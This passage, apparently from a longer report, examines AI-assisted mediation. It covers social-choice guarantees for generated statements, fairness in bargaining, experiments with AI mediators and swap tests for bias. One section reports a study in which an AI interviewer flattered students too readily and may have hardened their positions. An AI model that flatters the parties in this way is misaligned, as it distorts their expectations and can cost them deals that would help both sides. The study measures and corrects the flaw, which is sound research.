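A small group can get a stronger guarantee if the mediator may publish several statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to turn many opinions into a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. With five statements for 100 people, any 20 people who agree closely enough are entitled to one. With a single text, the group would have to include all 100 people, so smaller groups get no such guarantee.

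The formal version of this promise is balanced justified representation. The procedure assigns each person to one statement, and each statement gets an equal number of people (or as near as possible). The slate fails if somebody can find a group of at least *n*/*k* people, where *k* is the number of statements, and a new statement such that

- everyone in the group would rate the new statement at least *θ*, and
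- everyone in the group rates their assigned statement below *θ*.

For example, the slate would fail the test if 20 of the 100 residents would all rate a statement about salty wells 5, but each was assigned a statement they rate 4 or lower. If just one of them was assigned a statement she rates 5, the slate would pass, even though the other 19 might be unhappy. A stricter rule, that no other statement could be better for everyone in a group, would sometimes be impossible to satisfy.

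For 100 people and five statements, the algorithm works like this:

1. The model looks for the statement with the highest possible 20th-best rating. In other words, it tries to please some 20 people as much as it can and ignores the other 80.
2. The system adds that statement to the slate, assigns it to the 20 people who like it most, and removes them from the pool.
3. It repeats the process with the remaining 80, then 60, 40 and 20.

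This can be proved by contradiction. Suppose 20 people would all rate some missing statement at least 5, but each rates their assigned statement lower. When the algorithm removed the first of them, all 20 were still in the pool, so the model could have written the missing statement. The statement it did write must therefore have satisfied 20 people at least as well, and the person removed was among those who liked it most. She must then rate her statement at least 5, which contradicts the assumption.

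The proof requires a model that can find the best possible statement and predict every rating correctly. GPT-4o could do neither perfectly. Its predicted ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, were off by 0.93 on average, though it put 86.7% of pairs of ratings in the right order. It was also bad at finding like-minded groups, so Fish and colleagues used a clustering method to find the groups and had the model write a statement for each one.

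In August 2024 the researchers tried the system on abortion policy. A sample of 100 Americans described their views at length, and the system wrote five statements. Three clearly supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and the fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to stay legal in cases of hardship. A fresh sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers assigned 20 of these people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. Under this assignment, 84 of the 100 had said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one had rated theirs below "well".

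These strong results may be due mostly to the slate format. When the researchers just asked GPT-4o for five representative statements, 78 people chose the top two ratings and three felt less than well represented. The more elaborate procedure had a clearer advantage when the researchers looked for neglected groups. The largest group with a shared complaint against its slate had five members, compared with nine for the simple request. Both were well below the 20 needed for a violation. However, the researchers could test only the statements they had, so some other statement might have united a larger group.

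A slate also doesn't reconcile the positions it lists, which is the hardest part of mediation. It can show that some residents want more water and others want a minimum flow, but the towns can't sign both. A slate would be more useful before the mediator drafts a compromise, for example to make sure that it has the main positions.

### A word limit and imperfect predictions

The sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), lets the organiser set a total length instead of a number of statements. Each group controls a share of the words in proportion to its size. With *n* participants, a statement of *c* words on a slate of *B* words needs *cn*/*B* supporters. If 1,000 residents share 500 words, the farmers' 15-word sentence about the dry ford needs 30 supporters, so the ten farmers cannot secure it on their own. The rule protects each minority's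 share of the words, but a minority whose share is too small for a sentence still gets nothing.

The sequel also works out how much the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. Suppose its only errors are that predicted ratings can be off by up to *β* and that the statements it writes may have as little as a fraction *γ* of the best possible statement's support. The guarantee then still covers groups that are 1/*γ* times the normal size and whose members all rate their assigned statements more than 2*β* points below the rating in question. With *β* = 1 and *γ* = 0.8, a group would have to be 25% larger than normal, and its members would have to rate their assigned statements more than two points below that level.

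Here *β* is the largest prediction error. On a scale from 1 to 6, a single prediction wrong by three points makes 2*β* equal to 6, and the guarantee then rules out nothing. An average error of just under a point, like GPT-4o's in the abortion trial, is weak evidence that the largest error is small.

Boehmer and colleagues tested their system on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, and it did better than four simpler methods on all of them. They tried 100 alternative statements against each slate, and between 5% and 19% of these exposed a group that the slate had unfairly neglected, compared with 13% to 68% for the other methods. With perfect predictions and drafting, the figure should be zero. GPT-4o judged all the slates, so it isn't clear how many of the neglected groups real people would recognise.

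### Choosing each word fairly

The methods so far apply fairness rules to finished statements. Carter Blair and Kate Larson object in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* that this lets the model decide what the statements contain. Their system takes account of every party each time it adds a token (a word or part of one).

The system represents each party with a language model that has read the party's opinion and writes as that party would. The party's reward for a token is the logarithm of the probability that its model gives that token. Suppose the draft so far reads "In a dry summer the upstream towns", and two of the towns' models give these probabilities for the next word:

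| Next word | Arden's model | Eastmouth's model | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| may | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| must | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| will | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

If the aim is to do as well as possible for the less satisfied party, "will" is the best choice. But a system that looks only one word ahead tends to drift into vague phrases that offend nobody. Blair and Larson therefore search further ahead. One version tries out short continuations before it commits to the next token. Another, called beam search, keeps several partial drafts and repeatedly drops the worst. Both look for the text with the highest value of

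min over all parties *i* of [log *p*ᵢ(token 1) + log *p*ᵢ(token 2) + …]

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that party *i*'s model gives each token after the text so far. This is the lowest-score rule again, with a score that the system can update after every word. The method carries no formal guarantee for a single statement, and after the search a model tidies up the text, which may undo some of the careful balancing.

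They do prove a guarantee for a lottery over texts. A lottery is in the ex-ante core if no group could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and dividing it among texts as it likes. Formally, no group with a share *s* of the parties can find another lottery that gives every member at least 1/*s* times their current expected value, and at least one member more.

In a simple case, the upstream towns' favourite text is worth 1 to each of them and 0 to Eastmouth, while Eastmouth's favourite is worth 1 to Eastmouth and 0 to the others. A lottery that always chose the upstream text would not be in the core, because Eastmouth could use its fifth of the probability to get its own text 20% of the time. A lottery that maximises the product of the towns' expected values is always in the core, and here it chooses the upstream text 80% of the time and Eastmouth's 20%. This is fair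 before the draw, but Eastmouth has an 80% chance of getting a text that is worthless to it. That might be tolerable if the towns negotiated every month, but hardly for a water agreement meant to last for decades. The guarantee also covers only the texts that the system considered. If it leaves out a text that everyone likes, there is no limit to how much worse the result can be.

Blair and Larson tested the search for a single statement on three questions from the Habermas Machine data. They measured how improbable each statement was under the model of the worst-off participant, so lower scores are better. Beam search averaged 2.87, choosing the best of four complete drafts averaged 6.35, and a simplified Habermas Machine averaged 9.67. But beam search had chosen its words using almost the same measure and the same underlying model, which gave it a large advantage.

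The advantage disappeared under a more independent test. GPT-4.1 ranked the statements from six methods on behalf of each participant, and the researchers recorded the worst rank each method received in a group. That worst rank averaged 3.33 for the best of 50 complete drafts, 5.07 for beam search and 5.40 for the Habermas Machine. Looking a few tokens ahead did worst, at 5.80. An operator who wants to help the least satisfied party may therefore do better to generate many complete drafts and choose among them with the lowest-score rule.

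The models that stand in for the parties are another weak point. Their probabilities correlated fairly weakly with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion, and even more weakly when the models saw less of each person's opinion. Eastmouth would probably be at a disadvantage here too, because its letter is short.

### What every guarantee assumes

All these guarantees depend on accurate predictions of the parties' preferences. Suppose the predictor misinterprets Eastmouth's letter and estimates Eastmouth's score for draft A at 7 instead of 1. Draft A then has the highest sum, product and minimum score, and it still wins by ranking, so none of these rules would protect Eastmouth from the error.

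They also assume that there is a good candidate among the drafts. If the mediator writes only A and two rewordings of A, the lowest-score rule will pick the version that Eastmouth hates least. Chooi and colleagues calculate how many drafts are enough. A mediator needs about 60 independent drafts to have a 95% chance that no group could block at least one of them, even after raising the threshold for a veto by only five percentage points. Identifying that draft is harder. Their proof for the veto method requires about 48,000 drafts at the same standard, though 20 were plenty in their simulations. Both figures apply only to drafts from the same source, so more drafts won't help if the model never writes about the wells.

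The mathematics also treats each party's preferences as fixed, but people in the Habermas Machine trials changed their minds after reading the group statements. According to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), researchers have barely explored how participants learn, persuade one another and vote without seeing all the options.

Fish and colleagues suggest a check that relies much less on the model. Participants would write their own statements and vote on them alongside the machine's slate, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a neglected group. A mediator that produces a single text could similarly let each town enter its own draft in the final vote. Eastmouth's real scores would then replace the predicted ones, and at least one candidate would deal properly with the wells. That draft might still lose by four votes to one under the Schulze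 method, so the towns would also have to agree on a rule that gives a strong objection some weight, preferably before anyone sees the drafts.

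## Compromises between two parties and the division of gains

Unlike the statements in the Habermas Machine trials, a contract or settlement is binding and specifies who pays, who owns what and who must do which job. Each party usually has reasons to keep secret what it would do without a deal. But if an outsider can measure how much each party gains compared with no agreement, they can check how a draft divides the benefits as well as whether the parties like it.

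### How a deal divides the gain

In a simple sale, the buyer has a highest acceptable price *b* and the seller has a lowest acceptable price *s*. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines the total gain from a deal as *b* − *s*. At a price *p*, the buyer gains *b* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *s*. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept as little as $40, the total gain is $60. At a price of $60, the buyer gains $40 and the seller gains $20.

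A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Suppose a mediator finds two ways to improve this deal:

| Version | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Buyer's share of the total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original deal | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Revision that adds 10 for the buyer alone | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Revision that adds 5 for each | 45 | 25 | 64% |

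Both revisions are Pareto improvements, so both parties could reasonably accept either one. Their acceptance would show that neither expects to lose, but not how they divided the extra 10. *PieArena* (2026), a test of negotiating models, defines a party's share as its gain over its fallback divided by everyone's combined gain. By that measure, which the table uses, the buyer still gets nearly two-thirds of the benefit after the even revision, because the original deal favored the buyer.

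The river towns face the same choice. If the upstream towns cut back in dry summers, everyone does better than under the permits whether the ordinary draw is 10.7 or 12.5 units. But each upstream town gains an average of only 0.06 units a day at 10.7, compared with 1.5 at 12.5, so Eastmouth gets nearly all the benefit from the lower draw.

A veto protects a party from drafts that would make it worse off, but it doesn't help anyone find a good one. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), a language model played three representatives, each bargaining for its own group. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, all at one group's expense. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both helped everyone. In 60 separate games that required unanimity, the model making the offer chose a plan that helped everyone in only six, although two of the four available plans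 would have done so. Showing it how many groups gained under each plan raised this to 31, about as many as random choice would produce.

### Improving a deal after both sides have agreed

Negotiators miss better deals partly because revealing what they need is risky. A buyer who wants a web domain for an imminent product launch will hide the deadline, since the seller could use it to hold out for more money. Once they have agreed on a price, she can safely mention the deadline, and the seller may admit that he wants to finish quickly too. In 1985 Howard Raiffa proposed using this moment for a "post-settlement settlement", in which an outsider looks for a better deal and the original stands unless both sides accept the new one.

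In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Russell Yang and Julian Nyarko tried this with an AI intermediary. They recruited 344 people in the United States to negotiate in pairs over the sale of a domain. One person played a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the other a small business owner who wanted it. In the treated pairs, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side privately for three minutes. It had access to the deal and the negotiation but not the parties' confidential instructions, so it could draw only on what they chose to reveal about their needs. A second stage of the system used both interviews to write a new proposal.

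Both parties accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 treated pairs (87%). In nine pairs only one party accepted, and in one pair both refused. People in treated pairs rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in pairs that kept their first deal. They also rated the agreement fairer to both sides, at 5.55 compared with 4.84.

The price stayed the same in 73 proposals and fell in two. The AI added terms other than price, which appeared in all 75 proposals but in only 12 of the same pairs' original deals. Seventy proposals dealt with payment or closing dates, and 65 with the work and fees of transferring the domain.

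The experiment does not show how buyers and sellers divided the added value. Yang and Nyarko measured satisfaction instead of scoring payoffs, and they combined buyers' and sellers' ratings. They compared acceptance by gender but not by role, so it isn't clear whether buyers or sellers were more likely to refuse.

A compromise that leaves the price unchanged can still divide the gains unevenly, because the other terms can be worth money too. A clause that makes the seller pay a $100 transfer fee costs him as much as a $100 price cut. Both parties may still accept a deal in which the seller pays the fee, speeds up the transfer and promises technical help, while the buyer pays a day earlier.

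Most of these proposals were plausibly Pareto improvements, since either party could have kept the old deal. But acceptance is weaker evidence than a calculation of each side's payoff. The researchers had told participants that the AI would look for "win-win improvements" and that their bonus depended on the whole agreement, which may have made extra clauses look valuable. They acknowledge that some of the added satisfaction may come from the attention participants received in an interview, because the other pairs had nothing similar.

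Older software for improving signed deals had much lower success rates. Yang and Nyarko cite a 1997 study in which three of the 14 pairs that reached this stage with an inefficient deal improved it, and a 2016 study in which 21 of 163 such pairs did. Those systems relied on numerical preferences stated before the talks and required the parties to reopen negotiations to get a better deal. The AI asked the parties about their current preferences and drafted the proposals itself. However, the success rates aren't directly comparable, because the older studies counted measured improvements while the new one counted accepted proposals.

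### An AI mediator in a heated dispute

In a dispute, the parties may be too angry to look for a deal that helps them both. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people each play an online seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o always played the buyer, who wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, untrained people mediated 50, and the other 59 had no mediator. Both the human and AI mediators could see what each party cared about most.

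To state their priorities, the parties divided 100 points among the issues. The buyer always gave 57 to a refund, 16 to removing the seller's review and 14 to keeping its own. Sellers gave an average of 39 to avoiding a refund, 30 to removing the buyer's review and 16 to keeping their own, with the rest going to apologies. These priorities leave room for a trade:

| Terms, leaving apologies aside | Buyer's points | Average seller's points |
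| --- | --- | --- |
| No refund, only the buyer's review stays up | 30 | 39 |
| Full refund, only the seller's review stays up | 57 | 46 |

Moving from no refund to the full refund is a Pareto improvement, even though the seller gives up the issue that matters most to her. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Sellers' negative emotions, which another model rated from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 before the AI's messages to 0.18 after them. The human mediators' messages had no significant effect on these emotions.

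The evidence for better outcomes is weaker. Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with the AI, 58% with a human and 54% with no mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The AI's points advantage over human mediators grew as the parties' priorities became more different. This was statistically significant for sellers (*p* = 0.04) but not for buyers (*p* = 0.16), and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for their combined points (*p* = 0.056). Because a failed negotiation scored zero points, some of the extra points may reflect more frequent deals instead of better ones.

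These results don't show that the AI favoured sellers, because the difference between the buyers' and sellers' results could be noise. The buyer was also an AI with the same priorities every time, so the experiment is weak evidence of how two people would divide the gains. A mediator can also propose how to divide things that aren't scored. Both AI suggestions that Hale and Gratch quote include the option of a full refund with the buyer paying for return shipping, although return shipping was not a scored issue. Two examples can't establish a bias, but a real buyer might have wanted to argue about who paid.

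### Preparing each party without flattering it

Bergen and Kraus tested their AI for pre-negotiation interviews by asking 38 students to prepare for a dispute among three roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty of them talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes, and the others talked to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by similar amounts in both groups. The AI also estimated the students' preferences with a typical error 36% smaller than the human mediators'.

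But the AI was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with people or praised them too readily. It affirmed the student's views in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the human rate of 18.9%. Students who had talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues an average of 0.20 points more important than before on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a human rated them 0.36 points less important. Bergen and Kraus interpret the increase as a hardening of positions, though the groups were too small to tell how much of it the sycophancy caused.

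In the sale above, the seller would accept as little as $40 and the buyer would pay up to $100. If an encouraging chatbot convinces the seller to refuse anything below $110, they will miss a deal that would have helped them both. If it raises her minimum only to $80, she may get a better price. A mediator that flattered both parties equally would be even-handed but could leave them with no deal. Lawyers already complain that clients who consult AI get unrealistic expectations and become harder to settle with, according to Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*.

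A separate module checked the AI's messages but rejected only 2.6% of them. Each compliment was probably acceptable on its own, but there were too many of them. Bergen and Kraus therefore told the AI to challenge vague answers, ask how the other roommates might see things, and test whether the student's hopes were realistic. They also made the checks stricter. With 22 new students, affirming messages fell to 16.8%, and the module rejected 22.2% of drafts.

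The students still became more confident about negotiating, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. The results for this second group don't include importance ratings, so it isn't clear whether less flattery made anyone more flexible. Nobody in either study went on to negotiate.

### Equal empathy for two views

For *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View*, researchers gave Claude 3 Opus pairs of views about public places, one from a person who felt safe or welcome and one from a person who did not. A separate model scored how closely each proposed compromise matched each view in empathy, and Claude used the scores to revise its proposals. The system then selected those with the smallest neutrality gap:

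gap = |score for view A − score for view B|

Fifty people each took the side of one of the two writers and rated five options. The two options from the empathy method were together the top choice 77% of the time, compared with 40% expected by chance. A compromise from step-by-step prompting without empathy scores was the top choice 18% of the time, and one from a single prompt 5%. The empathy scores seem to have helped, although the raters were guessing what somebody else would accept.

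The gap does not reflect how high the scores are. A compromise that scores 0.2 for both views has a gap of 0, so it is chosen over one that scores 0.9 and 0.8. The revision step is meant to raise the scores, which reduces this problem, but the final selection depends only on the gap. The researchers plan to account for the level of empathy, and they acknowledge that the measure does not cover social biases or differences in power.

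A score for empathy also omits what each person would gain from the compromise or have to contribute. In one of their examples, a resident who feels safe suggests more streetlights, and another who feels unsafe wants security, cameras and a ban on drug users. The proposal they call balanced is for pairs of volunteers to host evening activities in the park. They consider motion-activated lights and discreet cameras unbalanced, because that proposal overlooks the first resident's belief in community. But the lights and cameras give both residents something close to what they asked for, while the volunteer scheme includes neither measure and requires people to work in the evenings. The scheme may still be the better idea, since it responds to the reasons behind the residents' requests, but an empathy score can't settle which proposal is better.

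### What simulated disputes can and cannot show

Simulations let researchers set every party's payoff and calculate exactly who gained. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) did this for 160 buying and selling tasks between AI agents. Claude's deals were efficient or nearly efficient 21.2% of the time, meaning that almost no change could help one side without hurting the other. Only 8.5% were also fairly evenly divided. GPT-5.4 reached efficient deals less often (14.5%), but its deals met both standards about as often (8.1%). Counting agreements would have missed most of these failures, because the agents reached agreement easily.

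Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 Chinese civil disputes. When all parties put the other side's interests first, they settled 97% of the time, but their satisfaction averaged only 53 out of 100. Parties who looked for solutions that met everyone's needs settled 99% of the time and averaged 61. This suggests a mediator could get a high acceptance rate by working with people who give in easily. However, the researchers had instructed the agents to give in, which may partly explain their lower satisfaction.

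Legal experts compared 20 of these simulations with mediations that other experts had reconstructed from the same cases. On most of the 18 aspects, they usually had no preference. The human version had its largest lead on the mediator's awareness of fairness, where the experts preferred it in five cases and the simulation in two. The automatic satisfaction scores agreed only weakly with expert judgments, though the experts agreed no better with one another.

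Simulated parties are probably too willing to settle. In Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, AI agents reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 supply-chain negotiations, whereas about half of the jersey disputes with human sellers ended without one. These tasks were very different, but *Talking terms* compared AI agents with people in similar negotiations and found the AI agents more inclined to agree, with potentially more unequal results. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that people adapted to differences in bargaining power, while the models tended to ignore them. Simulations are useful for finding faults in a mediator, but they are a poor guide to how often real parties would walk away or what a weak party would accept.

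### Unequal fallbacks

A neutral formula can divide a gain equally and still leave the parties with very unequal results. Hakimov et al. (2026), in *Online Dispute Resolution*, registered an experiment in which two people divide 100 points and each has a secret fallback. Each person *i* sends the platform a request *r*ᵢ. If the requests add up to no more than 100, the platform recommends

*x*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + (100 − *r*₁ − *r*₂) / 2

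so each gets the amount requested plus half of the remainder. Suppose one person's fallback is 60, the other's is 20, and both request exactly that. The formula recommends 70 and 30. Each gains 10, but one ends up with more than twice as much as the other. The product rule, applied to gains over the fallbacks, chooses the same division.

An even split would fail here, because the person with a fallback of 60 would refuse 50. The mediator could recommend 62 and 38, which gives the weaker party 18 of the 20 points gained. Both parties would still do better than without a deal, but the stronger party could fairly say that the mediator had taken a side. Splitting every resource equally doesn't avoid the issue either. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) found that when AI negotiators requested equal amounts of a shared resource, they missed a better outcome almost half the time, because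 their projects had different needs.

People also have a reason to exaggerate. If the two people request 75 and 30, the total is 105 and the platform recommends no deal, although they could have shared a gain of 20. In one version of the experiment, after such a failure, an algorithm predicts each person's fallback from their request and uses the predictions in the formula. If it predicts 65 and 15, it recommends 75 and 25, and its errors halve the weaker party's original gain. The registration does not list the payoffs, but according to a July update, people's requests did not differ significantly when this algorithm was in use.

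A mediator can be useful without knowing the parties' fallbacks exactly. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested a theory in which a mediator makes peace more likely despite knowing less than the parties and being unable to enforce anything. In the experiment, though, small departures from the truth led to significantly more conflict.

One way to check a mediator for bias is to swap the parties' fallbacks, meaning what each gets if there is no deal. If Arden receives 70 points when its fallback is 60 and Eastmouth's is 20, Eastmouth should receive 70 when the fallbacks are swapped. Dinc, Kesten and Ozyurt (2026), in *An experiment on algorithmic mediation*, are making this comparison in a trial that runs until March 2027, and are also testing whether it matters if people can see each other's gender. A mediator that passes gives parties in the same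 circumstances the same result, but it may still reproduce every inequality between the parties' circumstances.

Some fallbacks are unequal partly because one party misjudges hers. A tenant may accept a bad settlement because she doesn't know that the law protects her. If a mediator tells her about her rights, the landlord will probably have to offer more, and if it says nothing, he benefits from her ignorance. Telling both parties the relevant law seems more defensible, because it corrects what the tenant believes about her fallback without changing what she is entitled to. In the Chinese simulations, however, the main model cited only 30% of the legal provisions that experts had listed, or 36% with a legal search tool.

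The parties can also agree to replace their fallbacks. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* describes a deadlocked dispute between a landlord and a tenant in which the mediator asked ChatGPT for a figure, and it suggested $275,000. Without seeing the number, both sides agreed to accept it if the talks failed. They then settled at $270,000. The unseen number can't have anchored them, but it had become the fallback for both. If they had failed to settle, a bias in ChatGPT's figure could have disadvantaged one of them.

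The hardest case is a fallback that is real but seems unjust. If the old permits left Eastmouth with only 20 units of water every summer, a draft that made it pay its neighbours a very high price for the other 30 could still leave all five towns better off. A mediator might propose a much lower payment on the grounds that upstream towns have no right to let a neighbour's wells turn salty. That would favour Eastmouth, perhaps rightly, but proposing the high payment would treat the permits as a fair starting point. The upstream towns could refuse either proposal, which would leave Eastmouth with its 20 units.

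## Testing a draft for bias and limiting the drafter's influence

The parties can test whether an AI mediator treats them alike by having it redraft a text as often as they like, with the names changed or the parties' letters in a different order. Delegates at the Law of the Sea conference could not test Paul Engo this way by asking him to write the seabed articles again as if he came from an industrial country.

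### The swap test

A swap test changes a detail that should not matter and checks whether the result changes. Researchers already use such tests on other AI decisions. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) describes 3,000 invented cases, each in two versions. The same person might be called James Smith in one and Jamal Washington in the other.

For a mediator, the test could go like this:

1. Before any drafting, each party lists its demands and states what would satisfy each one. Eastmouth might accept "must leave 50 units" but not "will endeavour to leave 50 units". Doing this early stops anyone from picking demands to suit the result.
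2. The mediator writes many drafts from the same letters.
3. Readers count how many of each party's demands survive in each draft. They see "Party A" and "Party B" instead of the real names.
4. The organisers swap the parties' names in the letters, leave everything else alone, and repeat the count.
5. They restore the names, then change the order of the letters, the language and the model, one at a time.

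Suppose Eastmouth negotiates with Arden alone, and each town has ten demands. Eastmouth keeps an average of seven under its own name and five when its letter carries Arden's name. If the model favours the name Eastmouth, as it may, Arden's demands should do better under that name. If Arden's demands also do worse after the swap, the cause is probably that the letters now describe a town called Eastmouth that lies upstream, which doesn't fit its name.

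A real party's name can greatly change how a model judges a statement. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements and varied only the supposed author. Agreement fell in all four when the supposed author was "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6 percentage points, and its agreement fell by 24 points on international relations.

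In one case, DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. A mediator that likewise used a party's identity as evidence of what that party ought to think could distort the position of any party that departs from its stereotype. However, the experiment measured agreement, and a model might draft more evenly than it judges.

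The order of the letters needs its own test because the evidence on its effect conflicts. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites work by Olabisi and Agrawal in which summaries of tweets could favour whichever dialect group came first. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no consistent effect of order. For the language test, a person could translate Eastmouth's letter into French and leave Arden's in English, then do the reverse.

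When organisers change the model, they should use different models to draft the text and to score it. *CC-Mediation* (2026) did this in simulated cross-cultural conflicts. Changing the scoring model lowered one measure of the mediator's effect by 0.10 to 0.15, though the effect remained. AI judges can also contradict each other. Low and colleagues compared statements from a prompt that asked for specifics with statements from a plain prompt. One AI judge found the specific statements more representative 26% of the time, while another did so 87% of the time.

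A mediator can pass every swap test and still be biased. If it favors irrigation over drinking water, Eastmouth's demands for drinking water will do badly whichever party's name is attached to them and whatever order they appear in. The name swap only separates the effect of who makes a demand from the effect of its content.

### Why one pair of drafts is not enough

Two drafts from identical letters will differ by chance. Suppose each of Eastmouth's ten demands has a 60% chance of appearing in the draft, whatever name is on the letter. If the mediator writes one draft under each name, the number of demands included will still differ by two or more about half the time. A single result of seven against five is almost no evidence of bias.

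Averages over many drafts are steadier. With *n* drafts under each name, and demands that survive independently, the 95% margin of error for the gap is about

1.96 × √(2 × 10 × 0.6 × 0.4 / *n*)

This is 4.3 demands for one draft, about 1 for 20 drafts and 0.4 for 100. An average gap of two demands over 20 drafts under each name is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. But real demands aren't independent, since a draft that favours Eastmouth on the wells may also favour it on costs. The organisers should therefore measure how much the counts vary between drafts instead of relying on the formula.

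*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of AI decisions about how urgently emergency patients need care, used two controls worth copying. The researchers ran 500 unchanged cases twice to see how often the answer changed anyway. They also replaced some patients' names with others typical of the same gender and race. Here the organisers could rename Eastmouth "Eastport". If the town loses two demands from that change alone, the original gap is weak evidence of favouritism towards Arden.

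A gap can also be real but too small to matter. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which changes one fact at a time about simulated survey respondents, points out that a common statistic can make a tiny effect look large. The statistic divides the average shift in answers by how much the shifts vary, so a model that shifts every answer by the same tiny amount gets a large score. Reporting the gap as a number of demands avoids this problem.

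Testing four kinds of swap also raises the risk of a false alarm. At the usual 5% threshold, an unbiased mediator would fail at least one of four independent tests nearly one time in five. If only one swap shows a gap, the organisers should repeat it with new drafts before concluding that the mediator is biased.

### Maximum equal approval

Counting the demands that a draft includes measures its coverage, but not whether the parties accept it. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, proposes a test of acceptance called maximum equal approval. People on each side say whether a text fairly represents their view alongside others. The best text is the one that the same share of each side approves, with that share as high as possible.

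In symbols, let *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) be the two sides' approval of draft *y*. Among the drafts that no other draft beats on one side without doing worse on the other, the rule picks the one with the smallest value of

|*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|

Suppose one side has 70% of the people and the other has 30%:

| Draft | Approval on the larger side | Approval on the smaller side | Total support | Gap between the sides |
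| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lopsided | 80% | 40% | 68% | 40 points |
| Even | 62% | 60% | 61.4% | 2 points |

Judged by total support, the lopsided draft wins, because among 1,000 people the even draft loses 126 supporters on the larger side and gains only 60 on the smaller. Judged by equal approval across the two sides, the even draft wins. If the larger side had less than about 53% of the people, the even draft would win under both rules, so the choice of rule matters most to small minorities.

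The rule can give a poor result when there are few drafts. It ranks a draft that 61% of each side approve above one that 85% of one side and 60% of the other approve, so one side's approval falls by 24 points while the other's rises by one. Stray and colleagues expect small rewordings to fill such gaps between drafts, so a mediator should look for better drafts before it settles for the first one that both sides approve equally.

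Researchers tested the idea with 7,434 Americans, who rated AI answers on 20 divisive issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, the more liberal side of each issue gave GPT-5.4's ordinary answers an average approval of 0.72, and the more conservative side gave them 0.60. The researchers then asked the same model for a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Approval became almost equal, at 0.69 and 0.68, and this format came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. A simple instruction can apparently remove most of the gap in approval, at least when the text only has to describe two positions rather than settle on terms.

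### When a side refuses to approve

The rule gives each side a reason to understate its approval. Suppose 45% of the larger side and 75% of the smaller side approve of a third draft. The even draft still wins if everyone answers honestly. But if half of its supporters on the smaller side pretend to dislike it, its approval there falls to 30% and the third draft wins.

People can also withhold approval sincerely, because they object to seeing the other side at all. On abortion, the balanced answer lost 26% of conservatives' approval compared with an answer that took their side. One reader of a balanced answer about school vouchers wrote that there were "not two sides of this coin". Stray thinks the best equal score might be only 20% on a question as bitter as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide.

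He replies in part that the survey should ask whether a text includes a view fairly, since people can agree that it does without liking the text. The later results support this. When a balanced answer replaced a one-sided one, approval fell by just under 10% on average, but agreement that the answer was fair fell by no more than 2%.

He also argues that equal treatment rests on the equal dignity of the people who hold the positions and does not imply that the positions are equally good. Another reason for it is that a faction excluded from democratic politics may turn against democracy. Stray and colleagues allow exceptions, such as incitement to imminent violence.

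This reply is convincing for a statement that reports what people think. It is weaker for a contract, because a clause on water cannot fairly include both 12.5 units and 15. It also doesn't address deliberate lying, since the survey participants had nothing to gain from a false answer. The river towns would have plenty to gain from one, so equal approval would be safer as a check on a draft, using a random sample of residents, than as the rule for choosing which draft to adopt.

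### Safeguards and what they cost

Tests find a bias, but the parties still need ways to limit what it can do to the text.

| Safeguard | Step it mainly protects | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competing drafts from different models | Choice among drafts | More to read |
| Bracketed alternatives | Wording | The parties still have to choose |
| Trace from each clause to its source | Material and condensing | May reveal confidences |
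| Written reasons for changes | Revision | May be wrong but persuasive |
| Correction of predicted preferences | Choice among drafts | Takes attention and invites exaggeration |
| Dissent annex | Condensing and revision | The annex binds nobody |
| Human editor | Wording | Pay, delay and the editor's own views |
| Right to reject | The final text | Possibly no agreement |

**Competing drafts** help only if they differ. A second model may well pick up arguments that the first left out, as happened with the comments on food benefits. But models can also share tendencies, as Habermolt's agents did.

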